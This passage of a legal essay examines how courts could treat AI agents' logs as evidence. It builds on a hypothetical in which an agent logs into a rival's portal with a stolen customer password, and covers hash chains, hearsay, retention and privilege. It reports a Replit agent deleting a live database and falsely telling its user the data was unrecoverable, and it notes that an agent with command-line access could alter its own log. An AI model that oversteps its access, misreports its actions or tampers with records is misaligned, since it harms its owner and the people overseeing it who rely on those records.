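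They also list five factors that should make a court more willing to treat an agent's conduct as intentional: its initiative, its persistence, how far its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. None of these concerns what a particular person knew. The fourth is the most worrying in a criminal case, because they suggest that courts might draw adverse inferences, or require less proof, when a defendant who controlled the deployment cannot explain what the system did. In a civil claim against a large company, that may place the burden of uncertainty on the party best able to reduce it. In the price-list owner's case, it would help to convict her for failing to explain a model that even its developer cannot fully explain. Gervais and Nay allow that conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, and that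 distinction should hold here.

Suppose the price-list agent had tried six public websites, two search engines and a trade magazine before it used the stolen password. It would have been just as persistent whether its owner hoped for a break-in or a public price list, because it received the same two sentences in either case. A prosecutor could present the persistence as a determined effort to get the list by any means, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't change the probability that she knew the agent would use a stolen password. It would change that probability if she had watched the same agent do this before.

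## Whether the log can be trusted

The timeline in the price-list case rested on the assumption that the log was complete and that nobody had tampered with it. But the company that sold the owner her agent keeps the log, and that company has an interest in what the log shows. If it shows her approving the use of a customer's password, the rival will probably blame her rather than the company.

A court needs to ask whether anyone has altered the log, whether it leaves anything out, and whether its contents are true. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If the seller never stored the approval requests, the log is incomplete even if nobody has altered it. A complete, unaltered log can still be wrong, because it includes any false statements the agent made. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, the investor who was using it,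 reported that the agent told him he could not recover the data, and that he then recovered it.

The model's own sentences are usually the least reliable part of a log. Ordinary software records the tool calls and their times, so if the model writes in its final report that the prices came from a brochure but the tool calls show a login, a court should believe the tool calls. The rival's server log is an even better check because the seller doesn't control it. Investigators must also compare the clocks. Suppose the owner's laptop records an approval at 09:35 and the rival's server records the login at 09:34. She seems to have clicked too late to affect anything, but if her laptop's clock is two minutes fast, she clicked before the login.

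### What the seller chose to record

The seller's engineers decide what an agent's log will record long before any crime occurs, and they mostly have bugs, cost and speed in mind. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a set of practice arguments for lawyers, includes an essay on these decisions. An agent might retrieve 400 passages of text, discard 380 of them and retry a tool that failed, but the log will contain only what the engineers thought worth storing.

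A seller can cut costs by storing only a sample of requests. If it stores one request in 100, chosen at random, the price-list login has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the log. Even if the agent had used stolen passwords 30 times that month, the log would have a 74 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 30) of containing none of those logins. Such a log would be very weak evidence for an owner who claimed that her agent had never done this before.

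A seller may also redact prompts to protect its users' privacy. Some systems store a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from the text, and delete the text itself. Nobody can recover the owner's two sentences from the hash. But if she kept her own copy, an investigator can compute its hash and check whether it matches the stored one. It will not match if she has changed even a comma.

Other gaps come from details that nobody thought to store. If a log names the service but not the model version, an expert can't tell from it which model to rerun. If it records who approved a request and when, but not when the request appeared on the screen, a reader can't distinguish a click after two seconds from a click after a minute's thought. Field names can also mislead. An entry called "guardrail_triggered" implies a working safeguard, so a lawyer should ask what the software had actually done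 before it wrote the entry.

The essay then calls the log "the first draft of its operator's defense", which suggests that companies design their logs with lawsuits in mind. ComplexDiscovery follows the essay with questions from an imaginary tutor, who accepts that companies design their logs but not that lawsuits are the motive. That seems fair, since a seller that logs only a sample of its requests is probably saving money on storage. There would be more reason to suspect its motive if it stopped recording viewing times a week after a customer complained about approvals, so a lawyer should ask for the logging settings and the history of changes to them, as well as the log.

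A common standard could make such gaps easier to spot. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, entered its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026, normally the last vote before publication. European law will also require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, after an amendment postponed the requirement. If the seller had promised to follow a standard, the seller would need to explain a missing field, but the model's final report could still be false even if the log met the standard.

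### Detecting an altered entry

Engineers can make changes to a log visible by linking its entries in a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its hash, and H is the function that computes hashes. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value, h(0).

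A toy hash chain is small enough to check by hand. Each entry has a number that stands for its text. The entry's hash is found by adding the previous hash to that number, squaring the total and keeping the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

- Entry 1, "Owner sends the task", is 217. The square of 0 + 217 is 47,089, so the hash is 089.
- Entry 2, "Owner approves outside websites", is 348. The square of 89 + 348 is 190,969, so the hash is 969.
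- Entry 3, "Agent logs in to the portal", is 563. The square of 969 + 563 is 2,347,024, so the hash is 024.

Now suppose an employee of the seller changes entry 2 to "Owner approves the customer's password", which has the number 351. An investigator recomputes the chain from the beginning.

| Entry | Hash stored in the log | Hash the investigator computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 089 | 089 | Match |
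| 2 | 969 | 600 | Mismatch |
| 3 | 024 | 569 | Mismatch |

If the employee also replaces the stored 969 with 600, entry 2 passes the test but entry 3 still fails. Once the employee replaces 024 with 569 as well, every entry passes, and nothing inside the log shows that anyone changed it. In a real log with a million entries, a computer could redo all the later hashes in seconds. The chain can reveal accidental damage, or changes by someone who can alter one entry but not the rest, but it can't reveal changes by the seller, who holds the whole log.

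The toy function has a second weakness. If the false entry had the number 474 instead of 351, its hash would also be 969 and the investigator would see no mismatch. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10 to the power of 77 possible results and was designed to make finding a second text with the same hash practically impossible.

Even a strong hash function cannot detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or a deletion from the end of the log. If the seller removes entry 3 and its hash, the two remaining entries still match their hashes, and the agent appears never to have logged in.

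### Why somebody else must hold a copy

A copy of a hash that the seller can't change would expose the seller's rewriting. If the investigator had written down 024 on Thursday, a log ending in 569 on Monday would reveal the change. The practical question is who should hold that copy.

A digital signature made by the seller does not solve this problem, because the seller can rewrite the log before signing it. The seller signs the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Once the police have the log, they can use the signature to show that nobody has altered it since the seller signed it. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a partial remedy in the late 1990s, in which the computer that keeps the log changes its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the computer at noon cannot forge the morning's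 entries. But the scheme relies on a separate, trusted machine to keep the original key, and a seller who also runs that machine can still forge everything.

To get a trusted timestamp, the seller sends its latest hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service sees only the hash, so it learns nothing about any customer. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described ways of doing this in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), and the company they founded began printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week in 1995. Anyone who altered a document time-stamped before a hash was printed would also have to change that hash in every library's copy of the newspaper to avoid detection.

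The more often the seller sends out a hash, the less time it has to alter the log. If it sends one only at midnight, it has more than 14 hours after the 09:34 login to rewrite the morning's entries. A hash every minute leaves it less than a minute, which is not long enough to discover a problem and invent an approval.

A dishonest seller could also keep two chains from the start, timestamp both and produce the more favorable one in court. A timestamp shows that a chain existed at a given time, but not that it was the only one. Giving the user a receipt with the latest hash each time she sends a task or approves a request would help expose a switch. If the hash on her receipt ends in 969 but the hash at that point in the seller's log ends in 600, at least one of them is wrong.

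The agent itself could also falsify the log. If it has command-line access, it may be able to edit files on the computer where it runs, including its own log, so the seller should store the log somewhere the agent cannot write to. This protects both the company and the owner, because otherwise neither could rule out that the agent had deleted a disputed approval request.

### Signing what the agent may do

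Several proposals would build such records into agents from the start. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving agents identifiers, monitoring them as they work and keeping logs of what they do. Tobin South and colleagues went further in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), proposing that agents carry signed credentials stating which person they act for and what that person has allowed. If the portal had required such credentials, they would have identified the price-list agent as working for the owner, whatever password it typed.

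Payment companies have a more immediate reason to want signed records, because someone has to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital "mandate". If she is present, she can sign for the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to act later, such as when concert tickets go on sale, she signs conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, introduced in 2026, similarly links the user's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase in a tamper-resistant record.

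The "intent" in that name is what a user authorised, but a criminal court may need to establish what the user knew. Suppose a user signs a mandate to buy "a report on our rival's prices" for up to $200. If the agent spends $2,000, her signature is good evidence that she did not authorise the purchase. If it spends $150 on a stolen customer file, the purchase is within her limit. The signature then shows that she wanted a report and was willing to pay for it, but not whether she knew that the report might be stolen.

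The signature also proves less about the wording than it would on a letter she had written herself. In the first version of Google's protocol, the shopping agent describes what the user wants and the user confirms the description. The words may therefore be the model's, and the user may have given the confirmation no more thought than any other click. Somebody else could also have been holding her phone. And because the price-list login was free, a payment scheme would not have required her signature beforehand.

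A signed mandate is still better than the evidence now available in the owner's case. It fixes the terms before the agent acts, so neither she nor the seller can later change them in their own favor. It would be particularly useful to a defendant who had set a clear limit that the agent then ignored.

### Hearsay and the agent's log

Before an American jury sees the log, a judge has to decide whether the rules of evidence allow it. One obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts often exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. But Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines a statement as a person's assertion, so a machine's output is generally not hearsay.

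In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a laboratory machine had found alcohol and the drug PCP in a driver's blood, and an appeals court held that its printouts were not statements by the technicians who ran it. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a marker on a Google Earth image showed that the border patrol had arrested a man on the American side of the border. Another appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically from coordinates. The court said that a marker would raise a hearsay problem if somebody had placed and labelled it by hand.

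An agent's log contains both automatic records and people's words. The login time is like the automatic marker. The owner's two sentences are a person's words, but prosecutors can use them against her because Rule 801(d)(2) does not treat a party's own statement as hearsay when her opponent offers it. It is harder to use other people's words, such as a note by the seller's support engineer saying that the agent had "behaved normally".

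Prosecutors might get that note admitted as a business record. Rule 803(6) covers records that someone with knowledge made at or near the time, if the business regularly made and kept such records. The judge can exclude the note if the defence shows that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. The seller's interest in the case is not enough by itself to show this, since most businesses have an interest in their own records, but the note's timing can be. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation. An engineer's note written the week after the rival complained might have the same problem.

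Hearsay rules are hard to apply to a sentence the agent wrote, such as "The user would approve of this", because no person made the statement. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks hearsay law probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School draws the opposite conclusion in a forthcoming article, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no rule clearly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. His proposal would suit a model's guess about its user better than it would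 suit the recorded time of a login.

Rule 704(b) also supports keeping such guesses from a jury. It bars an expert witness in a criminal case from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. Even a psychiatrist who had examined the owner for a week could not tell the jury that she intended the break-in, so it would be strange to let a model do so after reading two sentences.

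### Proving that the log is genuine

The party offering the log must also authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim it is. The standard is low because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that this is the log of the owner's task, and leaves most arguments about its accuracy to the jury.

Rule 901(b)(9) seems designed for computer records. It lets a party authenticate evidence by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. Lawyers seldom use it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, found 19 federal opinions that discussed authentication under the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Thirteen mentioned the simpler method of calling a witness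 who knows about the item. Written opinions leave out the cases in which nobody objected, but these suggest that testimony from the seller's engineer would be more useful than an argument about how the software works.

The engineer may not have to come to court, because since 2017 Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process produced a record. But a federal court in Mississippi refused to treat data about a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that produced it.

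Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, and lawyers usually satisfy it with hashes. An examiner computes one hash from the seller's original file and another from the copy, and certifies that they match. Matching hashes are good evidence that the copy is exact, but if an employee changed the approval request before the examiner arrived, both files contain the change and the hashes still match. The certificate under Rule 902(13) has the same limit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says it "covers authenticity, but does not assure reliability".

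Nobody knows how strict judges will be about agents' logs in particular. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first court order that directly tested the authentication of such a log.

### The rule that stalled

American judges have spent three years considering whether AI evidence needs its own rule. Expert witnesses have to show that their methods are reliable, and the judges' main proposal, Rule 707, is meant to stop parties from avoiding that test by offering an AI system's output without an expert.

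The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The draft required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony if it would count as expert testimony when given by a human. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

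The draft received more than 70 written comments. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, worried that the draft would cover routine material such as location data and surveillance footage. Others objected that poorer litigants could not afford the experts. The Department of Justice thought that the existing rule on experts was enough, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

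The committee rewrote the draft on 7 May 2026. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert, although in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. The committee then decided not to republish it until technology experts had examined it. Proskauer attributes the decision to the Standing Committee, the senior body that met on 3 and 4 June, but the report of the committee that rewrote the draft shows that it had already held back the rule in May. The law firm Baker Botts gives the same account.

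An October symposium was meant to consider whether the rule is necessary at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule could take effect no earlier than December 2029, according to the Texas Law Review essay.

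Rule 707 would probably not have covered most of an agent's log. A record that the agent sent a password at 09:34 does not need an expert's opinion. The rule would be more relevant if the seller ran another model over the log and offered that model's conclusion that the agent had followed the owner's wishes as evidence. Under the committee's draft notes, a judge would ask what records such a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Those questions are sensible for any agent's log, whether or not the rule is adopted.

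The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but thinks it unnecessary for now. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Under the draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side must then prove that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

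The draft covers text as well as video, so it could apply to a forged log. But the seller's employee could change "outside websites" to "the customer's password" in an ordinary text editor, without AI. The higher standard would then not help the owner, although the forgery would be just as damaging to her. Showing the jury how easily anyone can edit a log would not help her either. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. The owner needs evidence about her own log, such as a receipt with a different hash.

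### England and the Post Office

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section because it was becoming impractical as computers grew more complicated, and Parliament did so in 1999.

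The Post Office was introducing an accounting system called Horizon at about that time. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, mostly of theft or false accounting, after Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Many of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies, and that Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had long denied that Fujitsu could do this. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

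Defendants could displace the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error reports. Repealing the presumption would not have been a complete remedy. The Court of Appeal's main criticism was that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's faults and disclose them, and a prosecutor who hides error reports could mislead a court with or without the presumption.

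In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence, as the start of a review, on how criminal courts should treat material that software generates. The Ministry distinguished this from material that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. An agent's log contains both kinds. The software recorded the owner's two sentences, while the model generated the final report and the note about leaked passwords. A reform that treated the whole log as one kind would therefore misclassify part of it.

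The presumption that a computer was working properly is also less useful when the computer runs a language model, because models sometimes produce false statements even when every part of the system works as designed. The agent that told Lemkin he could not recover his data may have had no fault in the usual sense. An English court could presume that the price-list seller's computers were working properly on Thursday and still have no reason to believe what the agent wrote about the owner.

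## Keeping, deleting and obtaining the records

Suppose the price-list owner's rival learns of the login six weeks later, when a customer asks about a download it never made. By then, some of the records a court could have examined will be gone, and several companies will hold the rest.

### Who has a copy

Because the model processes the whole history again at every step, a seller that rents its model from another company sends that company nearly the whole trajectory many times.

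| Holder | What it has in the price-list case | How long it keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Her two sentences, the final report, the price list | Until she deletes them |
| The seller of the agent | The system prompt, tool calls, results and approvals | Whatever period it has chosen |
| The model provider | The text sent to the model and the text it wrote | Often 30 days for business customers, sometimes no time at all |
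| The rival, which runs the portal | The time, account and network address of the login | Whatever period it has chosen |

Providers' retention terms vary by customer and change often. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally deleted business customers' text within 30 days. They have also offered some customers "zero data retention", under which the provider stores almost nothing once the model has answered. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said that from 9 June 2026 the company would keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days to check for misuse. This applied on every platform, even to customers with zero data retention.

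Anthropic softened that policy less than three months later. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that stores the data in a cloud the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

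This protects customers' secrets, but if the seller controls both copies, an investigator cannot independently check the seller's log unless the storage is tamper-evident.

Consumers' records usually last longer. A ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then normally removes it within 30 days. OpenAI could keep deleted conversations and screenshots for 90 days if they came from Operator, a browser agent it released in 2025. Consumer terms that Anthropic announced the same year allow it to keep chats for five years if the user lets it train models on them.

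Even if the provider stores nothing, a copy may be on the user's computer. Claude Code, for example, saves transcripts there for 30 days by default, and the user can change that period.

### Duties to keep records, and to delete them

No general law requires the seller of an ordinary agent to keep its logs. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, to record events automatically. Article 19 will require providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) will require the same of deployers.

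According to ComplexDiscovery, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, although many lawyers believed that they began on 2 August 2026. An agent that fetches price lists is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so its seller would probably have no duty under these articles even after the postponed dates.

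American financial firms already have stricter duties. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep the business communications they send and receive for at least three years, along with any approvals of them. If a broker's AI agent emails a client, the firm must keep the email even though no employee wrote it, and probably also the record of the employee who clicked "approve". It is less clear whether a prompt is a communication, since an employee typing instructions into a model isn't obviously communicating with anybody. A cautious firm would save prompts anyway, because regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion for failing to archive business messages that staff sent on WhatsApp and other channels.

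Under the General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, however, a company may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can often demand that the company erase data about them. An agent's log may contain a lot of personal data, much of it about people who never used the agent, such as the customer whose password it found. A seller with European users therefore can't keep every log forever in case somebody sues.

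But both laws let a company refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or must keep under another law. The seller can defend a rule that deletes all logs after 60 days, but it would struggle to cite privacy for deleting the owner's log the day after the rival's lawyer wrote to it.

### When the log has gone

In an American civil case, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be well before anyone files a claim. A letter from the rival's lawyer would trigger the owner's duty. The seller's duty might begin earlier if its staff had read several complaints about stolen logins and expected one of them to lead to a lawsuit.

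From then on, a party has to suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant records. Lawyers usually do this by writing to the employees who hold documents. ComplexDiscovery points out that agents' logs rarely appear on the charts that list those employees, so an automatic program may keep deleting them after everyone has received the letter.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court may do about lost electronic records. The judge works through these questions:

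1. Should the party have preserved the record because it anticipated litigation or was already in it?
2. Did the record disappear because the party failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the record or replace it from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure the harm, and no more.
5. Did the party act with the "intent to deprive" the other side of the record? Only then may the judge tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against that party.

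If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the rule provides no remedy. An owner who deletes her chat may escape sanctions in the civil case because the seller still has an identical copy. Even gross carelessness doesn't meet the test in the last question, so the judge has to infer a second state of mind, usually from when the deletion happened and what was deleted. It looks bad if she kept 200 other conversations and deleted only this one an hour after the lawyer's letter arrived.

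At the other extreme, if the seller routinely deletes every log after 30 days and had no reason to expect a claim, it has broken no duty under Rule 37(e). The missing log is also not evidence of what the owner knew, because the seller would have deleted it whether or not it helped her.

A retention period chosen to avoid keeping evidence is harder to judge. The ComplexDiscovery essay on log design points out that the people who set these periods have often heard how much it costs to produce documents in litigation. They may simply want fewer to produce. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. It saw nothing wrong, in ordinary circumstances, with a manager telling staff to follow such a policy.

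Once a company expects a dispute, it has a duty to preserve relevant records. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on, and Google still left that choice to each employee after Epic Games and others sued over its app store. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation, and he told the jury at Epic's trial that it could infer the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google. Another judge, Amit Mehta, declined in 2024 to sanction Google for similar conduct, because a sanction would not have changed his conclusion that Google had broken competition law.

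The same facts may also amount to a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1519, which prohibits knowingly destroying, altering or falsifying a record with intent to impede a federal investigation. The investigation need not have started, because the statute also covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" one. The maximum sentence is 20 years, while the owner would normally face at most five for a first break-in committed for commercial advantage. She could be acquitted of the login because nobody could prove that she expected it, and still go to prison for deleting the chat when she heard that the FBI was asking about it.

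A seller that shortens its retention period to save on storage does not commit this offence. One that shortens it because it expects federal agents to ask about stolen passwords may well do. The new setting would look the same in both cases, so investigators would need the messages in which staff discussed it. (If a user switches logging off before a task, a court may also ask whether she was avoiding knowledge of what the agent would do.)

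English lawyers must tell their clients to preserve documents as soon as litigation is in prospect, including any that a retention policy would otherwise delete. Someone who destroys evidence to defeat a criminal case can be guilty of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

### The OpenAI preservation order

Preserving evidence can affect people outside the dispute. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles and worried that users were deleting the conversations that would show it. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

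The order covered conversations that users had deleted, some of which were presumably about illnesses, marriages and crimes. OpenAI had promised in its terms to remove them within 30 days. The order did not apply to business customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. A ChatGPT user named Aidan Hunt asked to join the case to object to the order, but the judge refused.

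OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September, when a narrower, negotiated arrangement replaced the order. Malkin also recounts that in November the court told OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations after removing details that identified users. OpenAI had argued that more than 99.99 per cent of them had nothing to do with the case. If so, fewer than 2,000 of the conversations the lawyers received were relevant. Removing names reduces the harm, but someone who describes their own divorce may still be recognisable.

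Judges have since used narrower methods. In July 2026, a federal judge in California told Anthropic to preserve a random selection of more than 500 million prompts and outputs, along with records containing certain search terms, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). A year earlier, a judge had refused to give music publishers the names of people who used Claude to get song lyrics, because she was not persuaded that the publishers needed them (Eslinger, *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case*, 2025).

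Random samples suit copyright cases because the dispute is partly about how often a model does something. They are nearly useless in the price-list case, which depends on one conversation. In that case, a court should order the seller to keep all of one account's records from one week, which would also intrude far less on other people.

### Warrants, subpoenas and discovery

Investigators can take records from the owner or demand them from a company. To search the owner's home or laptop without consent, they normally need a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime.

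A demand to a company may also fall under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when companies that offer communication or data-processing services to the public may disclose their customers' communications. Federal investigators can get a customer's name, payment details and network addresses with a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval. In practice, they get a warrant for the content, such as the owner's two sentences. They can also send the company a letter requiring it to preserve the records it has for 90 days, renewable for another 90. If the company deletes logs after 30 days, the logs may be gone before investigators get a warrant unless they send that letter first.

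The rival has fewer options. The Act contains no exception for civil subpoenas, so courts generally send litigants to the account holder. If the rival sues the owner, it can use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", including records the owner can download from her own account. Some litigants still subpoena the provider. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a 2026 New York case described in Bean Kinney's *AI Discovery After Heppner*, one side subpoenaed OpenAI for the ChatGPT prompts of an opponent who had no lawyer.

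It is also uncertain how far the Act protects conversations with a model. The Act protects content held by a data-processing service only if the provider has no authority to read it for its own purposes, and a company that trains models on its users' chats has that authority. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that Snap and Meta could not rely on the Act to resist a defendant's subpoena. The state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the decision, so it is a weak precedent. If that reasoning is right, consumers who allow training may have less protection than businesses that forbid it.

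The Act restricts defendants more than it restricts the police. Suppose the owner suspects that her sales manager used a personal AI account to plan the break-in. She can consent to the release of her own conversations, but she can't get a warrant for the manager's account, as the police can. Most courts have held that the Act also blocks a defendant's subpoena for someone else's content, so she would have to persuade the prosecution to search the account.

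Since 2022, an agreement between Britain and the United States has let British police send orders directly to American providers, but only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The basic offence of unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act carries a maximum of two years. Unless investigators suspect a more serious offence, they have to ask the American authorities for help, and a log kept for only 30 days may be deleted before they reply.

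### Heppner and Warner

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether people could keep their AI conversations from the opposing side. Bradley Heppner was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used a consumer version of Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home found about 31 of these documents.

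His lawyers invoked attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected both arguments. He held that privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. Sharing the reports with lawyers afterwards could not make the reports privileged. The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the reports did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

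In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused. He wrote that the request was late and that the material was irrelevant or at most marginally relevant. Even if the company could otherwise have obtained the material, it was protected as Warner's work product.

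| | *Heppner* | *Warner* |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Person who used the AI | A defendant with lawyers, who had not told him to use it | A claimant representing herself |
| How the other side sought the records | It had already seized them under a warrant | It asked for them in discovery |
| Protection claimed | Attorney-client privilege and work product | The ruling rests on work product |
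| Result | Not protected | Protected |

The most important difference is that Warner had no lawyer, so her own analysis was the only legal strategy on her side. Heppner had lawyers, but they had not asked for the reports, and Rakoff thinks the work-product doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. A Colorado judge adopted this distinction in *Morgan v. V2X* in March, describing a person without a lawyer as "simultaneously the party and the advocate", as quoted by Bean Kinney.

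The two judges seem to disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot counts as telling a third party. Rakoff treated it that way, while Patti wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons". Their results are still compatible, because telling almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, whereas work product normally loses its protection only if it is disclosed to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

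Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* attributes the result in *Heppner* partly to the version of Claude that Heppner used. An executive with a business account that bars training and stores nothing would have a better argument on confidentiality, though the communication still wouldn't be with a lawyer. Rakoff's reasoning from the privacy policy may also be too broad. Email companies reserve the right to disclose messages in some circumstances, and courts don't usually hold that clients lose their privilege by emailing their lawyers.

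He left open the possibility that if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, it would have counted as the lawyer's agent, just as an accountant can when helping a lawyer understand a client's books. In the price-list case, that could protect research the owner does at her lawyer's request after the rival threatens to sue. It would not protect her original two sentences, which she wrote to get some prices rather than to prepare for a lawsuit.

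### Prompts written to build a case

Lawyers and experts also use AI to produce evidence, and their opponents want to see how. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of copyright infringement because Claude reproduced song lyrics. The publishers planned to call investigators who had obtained lyrics from Claude after Anthropic added safeguards, and to argue that anyone could have done the same.

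Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ruled in December 2025 that, to cross-examine the publishers' investigators, Anthropic needed their failed prompts as well as their successful ones. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that she ordered the publishers to produce everything that investigators and client witnesses had submitted after the lawsuit began. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025), this included prompts that lawyers had drafted for the investigators. She protected the lawyers' own prompts and those from before the lawsuit, when the publishers were not testing the safeguards.

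The publishers had to give only totals for the earlier prompts. If they were "supplying the numerator", she wrote, Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". The number of attempts matters because ten successes in 12 attempts is a far higher rate than ten in 12,000. Likewise, if a prosecutor's expert reruns the price-list task, the defence should learn about every run, including those in which the agent found a brochure and stopped.

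The case has since moved to whether Anthropic's use of the lyrics was fair. At a hearing in late October 2026, the district judge complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

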